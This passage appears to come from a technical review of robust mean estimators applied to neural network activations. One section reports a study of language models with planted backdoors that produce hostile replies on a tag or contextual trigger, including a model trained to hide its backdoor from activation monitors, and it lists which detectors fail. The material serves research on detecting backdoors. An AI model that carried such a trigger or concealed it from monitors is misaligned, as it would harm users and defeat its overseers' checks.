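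Rescaling helped in 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions came from a training recipe that already produced activations of fairly even length, and in one of those two, errors rose slightly, from 25.7% to 28.3%. This pattern supports the view that the Gaussian assumption was the problem, because correcting the violation helped mainly in the networks that had it.

Variation in length could produce the heavy tails that Simon and colleagues found in protein models, so rescaling might work on those models too. In language models with large constant coordinates, the analyst would have to subtract a common centre before rescaling, for the reason given earlier.

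### Backdoors in language models

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tested the Mahalanobis distance, with and without rescaling, on language models with backdoors that made them give a hostile reply when a trigger was present. The trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt in the simple version, and a biography from which the model could infer that the user was a software engineer in the contextual version. A third model had extra training that made its activations on triggered prompts harder to tell from those on normal prompts. The detectors again had clean reference data.

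| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, rescaled | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tag, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Simple tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.992 |
| Contextual | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |
| Trained to hide | 0.660 | 0.853 | 1.000 |

The figures are AUROCs, and those for the simple tag come from the end of training. Early in training, after 1,024 examples, the Mahalanobis distance reached only 0.779 on Gemma and 0.790 on Llama. The detector improved as the model learned the backdoor more thoroughly, much as the spectral methods did better with more poisoned images.

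Rescaling made little difference except on the model trained to hide its backdoor. On the contextual backdoor, detection was close to guessing with or without rescaling, although the model followed the trigger correctly 97% of the time. TED, a detector that uses the topology of the activations instead of a Gaussian, reached 0.761 on the contextual backdoor and 0.910 on the hidden one, so the activations did contain some useful information.

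Functional attribution, which Keenan and colleagues propose, uses the model's losses instead of its activations. It makes many small changes to the model's weights and checks whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the loss on trusted inputs. If the losses are only weakly related, the model probably handles the new input by a different mechanism. This takes much more computation than a Mahalanobis distance, so they suggest running a faster activation-based monitor first and using functional attribution on the inputs it flags. For a backdoor like the contextual one, the first monitor would have to flag a large share of normal inputs to avoid missing most of the triggered ones.

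## Why do some estimators keep working when the assumptions fail?

Most of the estimators that kept working on activations either can't lose much good data or were tested on outliers that happened to lie far from the rest of the data. The ones that failed often treated ordinary features of activations, such as unequal variances, as signs of corruption. Parts of this explanation can be proved or calculated, but others fit the experiments and remain untested, and two findings about QUE appear to conflict.

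### False alarms on clean data

The eigenvalue filter and QUE delete samples until the largest eigenvalue falls below a threshold, a rule that works only if clean data vary about equally in every direction. In the earlier spectrum, one direction has variance 400 and the other 4,095 have variance 1, so the average variance is 4,495/4,096, or about 1.097. Rescaling the data to an average variance of 1 makes the largest eigenvalue 400/1.097, or about 365. At n = 800, the corrected threshold is about 13, so the largest eigenvalue of clean data is about 28 times the threshold. More data would widen the gap, because the threshold falls towards 1 while the eigenvalue stays near 365.

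The filter then projects the samples onto the top direction, where their standard deviation is about 19, and compares them with a Gaussian of standard deviation 1. The version Anderson and Phillips used finds the smallest distance beyond which there are more than five times as many samples as expected under that Gaussian, and deletes every sample farther out. At τ = 0.1 that distance is about 1.1, so one round deletes about 95% of the clean samples.

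The false alarm is certain for any data with this spectrum. It probably also caused the filter's failures on embeddings, although Anderson and Phillips don't report the embeddings' spectra. The filter failed even on clean embeddings, where it had no outliers to miss. It worked fairly well on synthetic data with milder differences in variance, where clean data would pass the test.

The calculation may also explain why the stopping rule rescued QUE but not the filter. The rule stops an algorithm once it has deleted more than 2τ of the data, but doesn't restore the deleted points. If the filter deletes nearly everything in its first round, the rule takes effect too late.

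### Limits on deletion

QUE deletes only a fraction τ/2 of the samples per round, so the stopping rule can take effect in time. The table shows the estimated effect of each procedure on clean Gaussian data with the same spectrum, at n = 800 and τ = 0.1.

| Procedure | Samples kept | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 800 | 2.4 |
| QUE with the stopping rule | About 600 | 2.7 |
| QUE without the stopping rule | About 300 | 3.8 |
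| Eigenvalue filter | About 36 | 10.7 |

QUE raises a false alarm here too, but with the stopping rule it does little harm. The same reasoning explains why the fixed-share version of the filter did well on clean embeddings.

Deletion can also bias the estimate. If the standard deviation in some direction is σ, deleting a fraction s of the data moves the mean in that direction by at most σ√(s/(1 − s)). For s = 0.2 the limit is σ/2, which is 10 units in the direction of variance 400. The mean can move that far only if every deleted sample lies on the same side of it. QUE scores samples by squared deviation, so it deletes from both sides, and the shifts mostly cancel if the data are roughly symmetric.

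Lee and Valiant use a similar bound in their proof. To keep the bias small, they require the number of deleted samples to be at most γ²/8 times the effective rank, where γ is their approximation parameter. At γ = 0.5 and an effective rank of 35, the limit is one deletion. The version tested on activations deletes 80 of 800 samples at τ = 0.1, so its small effect on clean steering data probably depends on the deleted samples being fairly balanced around the mean.

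A limit on how many samples an estimator can delete explains why it does little harm, but not how it finds outliers. The fixed-share filter was harmless on clean embeddings but failed when Anderson and Phillips mixed in embeddings of a second sense of the word. They suggest that QUE does better because it scores all the unusual directions together, while other methods need more rounds and may delete too many samples before they reach the direction that contains the outliers. This is a conjecture, but it fits the difference between the two results.

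### Outliers that lie farther out

The Lee-Valiant estimator helps only if the outliers are farther from its first estimate than most inliers are. A short calculation shows when to expect that. Let V be the inliers' total variance and W the outliers', let D be the distance between the two centres, and suppose the first estimate is off by s towards the outliers. The average squared distance from the first estimate is V + s² for an inlier and (D − s)² + W for an outlier. The outliers are farther away on average when

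D² − 2sD + W > V.

If the two groups are equally spread out, this condition becomes D > 2s, so the first estimate only has to be less than halfway to the outliers. Even the plain mean meets this condition whenever the outliers are a minority. The outliers' spread therefore matters a lot. In steering data, examples of another behaviour probably vary about as much as examples of the intended one, which would favour Lee-Valiant.

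The main simulated cluster was much tighter, with W equal to a tenth of V. In 500 dimensions, its samples were about 23.5 units from the true mean, compared with 22.4 for a typical inlier. But the cluster shifts the plain mean by 2.2, and a shift of more than 1.1 is enough to put its samples closer to the estimate than a typical inlier is. Anderson and Phillips found that a better first estimate reduced Lee-Valiant's error, but they saw little point in combining the two because the result was no better than the first estimate alone.

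The outliers also have to stand out from the natural variation in the inliers' distances. For standard Gaussian data in 4,096 dimensions, the average gap between the outliers' and inliers' squared distances exceeds one standard deviation of the inliers' squared distances when D is above about 11. For the spectrum with one variance of 400, D has to be above about 27. Both figures assume that a tenth of the samples are corrupted, that inliers and outliers have equal spreads, and that the first estimate is the plain mean. This could explain why the estimator gained little on cat images contaminated with dogs, and why it sometimes discarded the wrong examples when two behaviours were similar.

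Distance can't explain one result. Anderson and Phillips repeated the cluster test with inliers five times as spread out and the cluster five times as far away, but left the cluster's own spread unchanged. Relative to the inliers' spread, the outliers were just as far away and more tightly clustered, which should have made the task harder. But Lee-Valiant did better, nearly matching the inlier mean except at very high corruption. The cause of the improvement may lie in the simulation.

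The arithmetic is sound, but its application to activations is supported but not confirmed, because Anderson and colleagues don't report how far the good and bad steering examples were from the centre. Newer proofs don't resolve this either. *All-Purpose Mean Estimation over R* addresses robustness to outliers for a different Lee and Valiant estimator from the one tested on activations, and that estimator works only in one dimension.

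### Averaging before taking a median

The coordinate-wise trimmed mean also discards a fixed share of the data, yet it failed badly on images, possibly because the coordinates are skewed. ResNet-50's final activations are averages of values that can't be negative, so many coordinates probably have a long tail on one side. Suppose each coordinate follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Trimming 10% from each end gives 0.83 instead of 1. Over 2,048 coordinates, that error of 0.17 per coordinate produces a Euclidean error of 7.7, compared with a sampling error of about 1.4 for 1,000 images. The coordinate-wise median, which also failed, would be off by about 14.

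Median of means avoids most of this error. By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent samples are closer to Gaussian than the samples themselves, so their median is closer to their mean. If the 1,000 images form ten blocks of 100, each block average has a median of about 0.997, and the combined bias falls to about 0.15. Averaging also makes heavy tails lighter, dividing the excess kurtosis by the block size. On Gaussian data, however, the median of ten averages is noisier than the plain mean, with an error about 18% larger. This agrees with the slightly worse results that Anderson and Phillips saw on clean data.

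The theorem explains why averaging helps with skew and heavy tails, but it doesn't explain resistance to outliers, because nearly all random blocks would contain some. Earlier sections suggested that the outliers were next to each other in the datasets. Anderson and Phillips's tests with different numbers of blocks support this. With 10% corruption, ten blocks worked notably better than three, but above about 15%, three blocks worked best.

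Adjacent outliers would produce that pattern. If they make up 10% of the data, they can contaminate one of ten blocks or one of three, so ten blocks are safer. At 30%, they contaminate about a third of the blocks either way, and three large blocks have less noise. With random assignment, the outliers would shift every block by about the same amount in both cases.

### Extreme inliers as outliers

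Theorists have proved that heavy tails and contamination are closely related problems. If n independent samples have variance at most σ² in every direction, then with probability at least 1 − β, setting aside a share of roughly log(1/β)/n of them leaves a set that is well behaved enough for the robust algorithms. An algorithm can treat the genuine samples that were set aside as if an adversary had planted them.

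If ε is that share, the error σ√ε becomes σ√(log(1/β)/n), the same extra term that Gaussian data have. At n = 800 and β = 1%, the share is about 0.6%, or five samples. Versions of the eigenvalue filter and of QUE have guarantees in both settings.

The match between contaminated and heavy-tailed data isn't exact. One way to estimate a mean in d dimensions is to estimate it along every line and take the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the points compatible with those estimates. This makes the error larger than the one-dimensional error by a factor of √(2d/(d + 1)), or about 1.41 when d is large. The increase is avoidable on heavy-tailed data, but *Beyond Catoni* (2023) proves that no algorithm can avoid it on contaminated data.

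The connection explains how QUE, the filter, PGD and LRV could beat the inlier mean on data from Student's t-distribution with ν = 3. The 10% of samples farthest from the mean account for about 56% of that distribution's total variance. Deleting that 10% from 450 clean samples in 500 dimensions would lower the error from 1.8 to about 1.35. The false alarms that made the filter fail on embeddings may have helped it on this data.

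Laplace data showed no such gain. Anderson and Phillips attribute the difference to the Laplace distribution's lighter tails, but the independence of its coordinates matters at least as much. In 500 dimensions, the samples' squared distances vary by only about 10%, so there are hardly any extreme samples to delete.

Treating extreme inliers as outliers can also do harm. In the earlier example, a coordinate equals 1,000 on 1% of tokens, so its standard deviation σ is about 100. Deleting those tokens causes an error of about 10 in the mean. The theory permits this error, since the bound σ√ε is also about 10 when ε = 0.01, but someone who needs the true mean would be better off keeping the tokens.

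### The conflict over QUE

QUE deleted too many samples on word embeddings unless a rule stopped it, but it often found no outliers on steering data. The two studies share two authors, and Anderson and colleagues note in their steering code's documentation that they copied the estimators from the earlier library. The table compares the conditions.

| | Word embeddings | Steering activations |
|---|---|---|
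| Samples | 400 | 800 in each set |
| Dimensions | 384 to 768 | About 4,096 |
| Rescaling by average variance | Yes | Not specified |
| Corrected threshold | 6.1 to 8.3 | 13.1, if used |
| Stopping rule | Tested with and without | Not specified |
| Outliers | Another sense of the word | Random text, swapped labels or another behaviour |

Anderson and colleagues conjecture that QUE found nothing because the inliers aren't Gaussian, and probably also because there are more dimensions than samples. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the false-alarm calculation, because unequal variances raise the largest eigenvalue and so should make QUE delete too much. Having few samples does raise the threshold, but only to 13.1. After rescaling, the largest eigenvalue equals d divided by the effective rank, so data in 4,096 dimensions pass the test only if their effective rank is above about 313.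 Llama-3.1-8B's effective rank was 35 even without the first token.

The type of outlier doesn't explain the conflict either. Swapped labels may add too little variance for QUE to find them, but we would then expect QUE to delete good samples, as it did on embeddings.

A difference in rescaling could explain both results. Anderson and Phillips rescaled the data as a separate step before running QUE, so someone could copy the estimator without that step. If activations have an average variance of 0.01 per coordinate and an effective rank of 35, their total variance is about 41 and the largest eigenvalue is about 1.2. Without rescaling, QUE would immediately return the sample mean. After rescaling, the largest eigenvalue would be 117, and QUE would start deleting points.

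Nobody has confirmed that this happened. The steering paper describes its settings only as the earlier defaults, and the documentation doesn't mention rescaling. By default the released scripts run only Lee-Valiant and the plain difference of means, so anyone repeating the comparison has to request QUE separately. Alternatively, activations at a single token position may have much more equal variances than activations in general. Reporting the largest eigenvalue before and after rescaling, along with the number of samples deleted, would distinguish between these explanations.

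### Checks before trusting an estimator

An analyst can check effective rank by dividing the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance by the average variance per coordinate and comparing the ratio with the corrected threshold. If the ratio exceeds the threshold on data known to be clean, the filter and QUE will raise false alarms. When the dataset is suspect, a high ratio could come from outliers or from natural variation, so it helps to read the examples at both ends of the direction of greatest variance. They may differ in something harmless, such as whether the answer letter was A or B.

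A histogram of distances from a rough centre shows whether Lee-Valiant can help. Ideally, the analyst plots known good examples alongside a few bad ones of the kind they expect. If the two histograms overlap almost completely, removing the farthest samples won't help much. The analyst should inspect any small group at very large distances before deleting it, because it may consist of first tokens or other genuine inputs.

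One test is to run the estimator on a trusted dataset, where it should barely move the mean. Deleting a random 20% of n samples with total variance V typically moves the mean by about half the sampling error, √(V/n). A much larger movement means the estimator is removing one kind of good example more than others. The analyst should also record how many samples the estimator deleted, since one that deletes none will pass this test but offers no protection.

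The last check is to replace some trusted examples with the expected kind of error, such as swapped labels or text from another topic, and compare the estimate with the inlier mean. The analyst should shuffle the data first so that median of means doesn't benefit from adjacent outliers, and try several shares of corruption with τ fixed, because the true share will be unknown in practice. For a steering vector, measuring its effect on the model's behaviour is also useful, since an error in the mean may change that effect very little.
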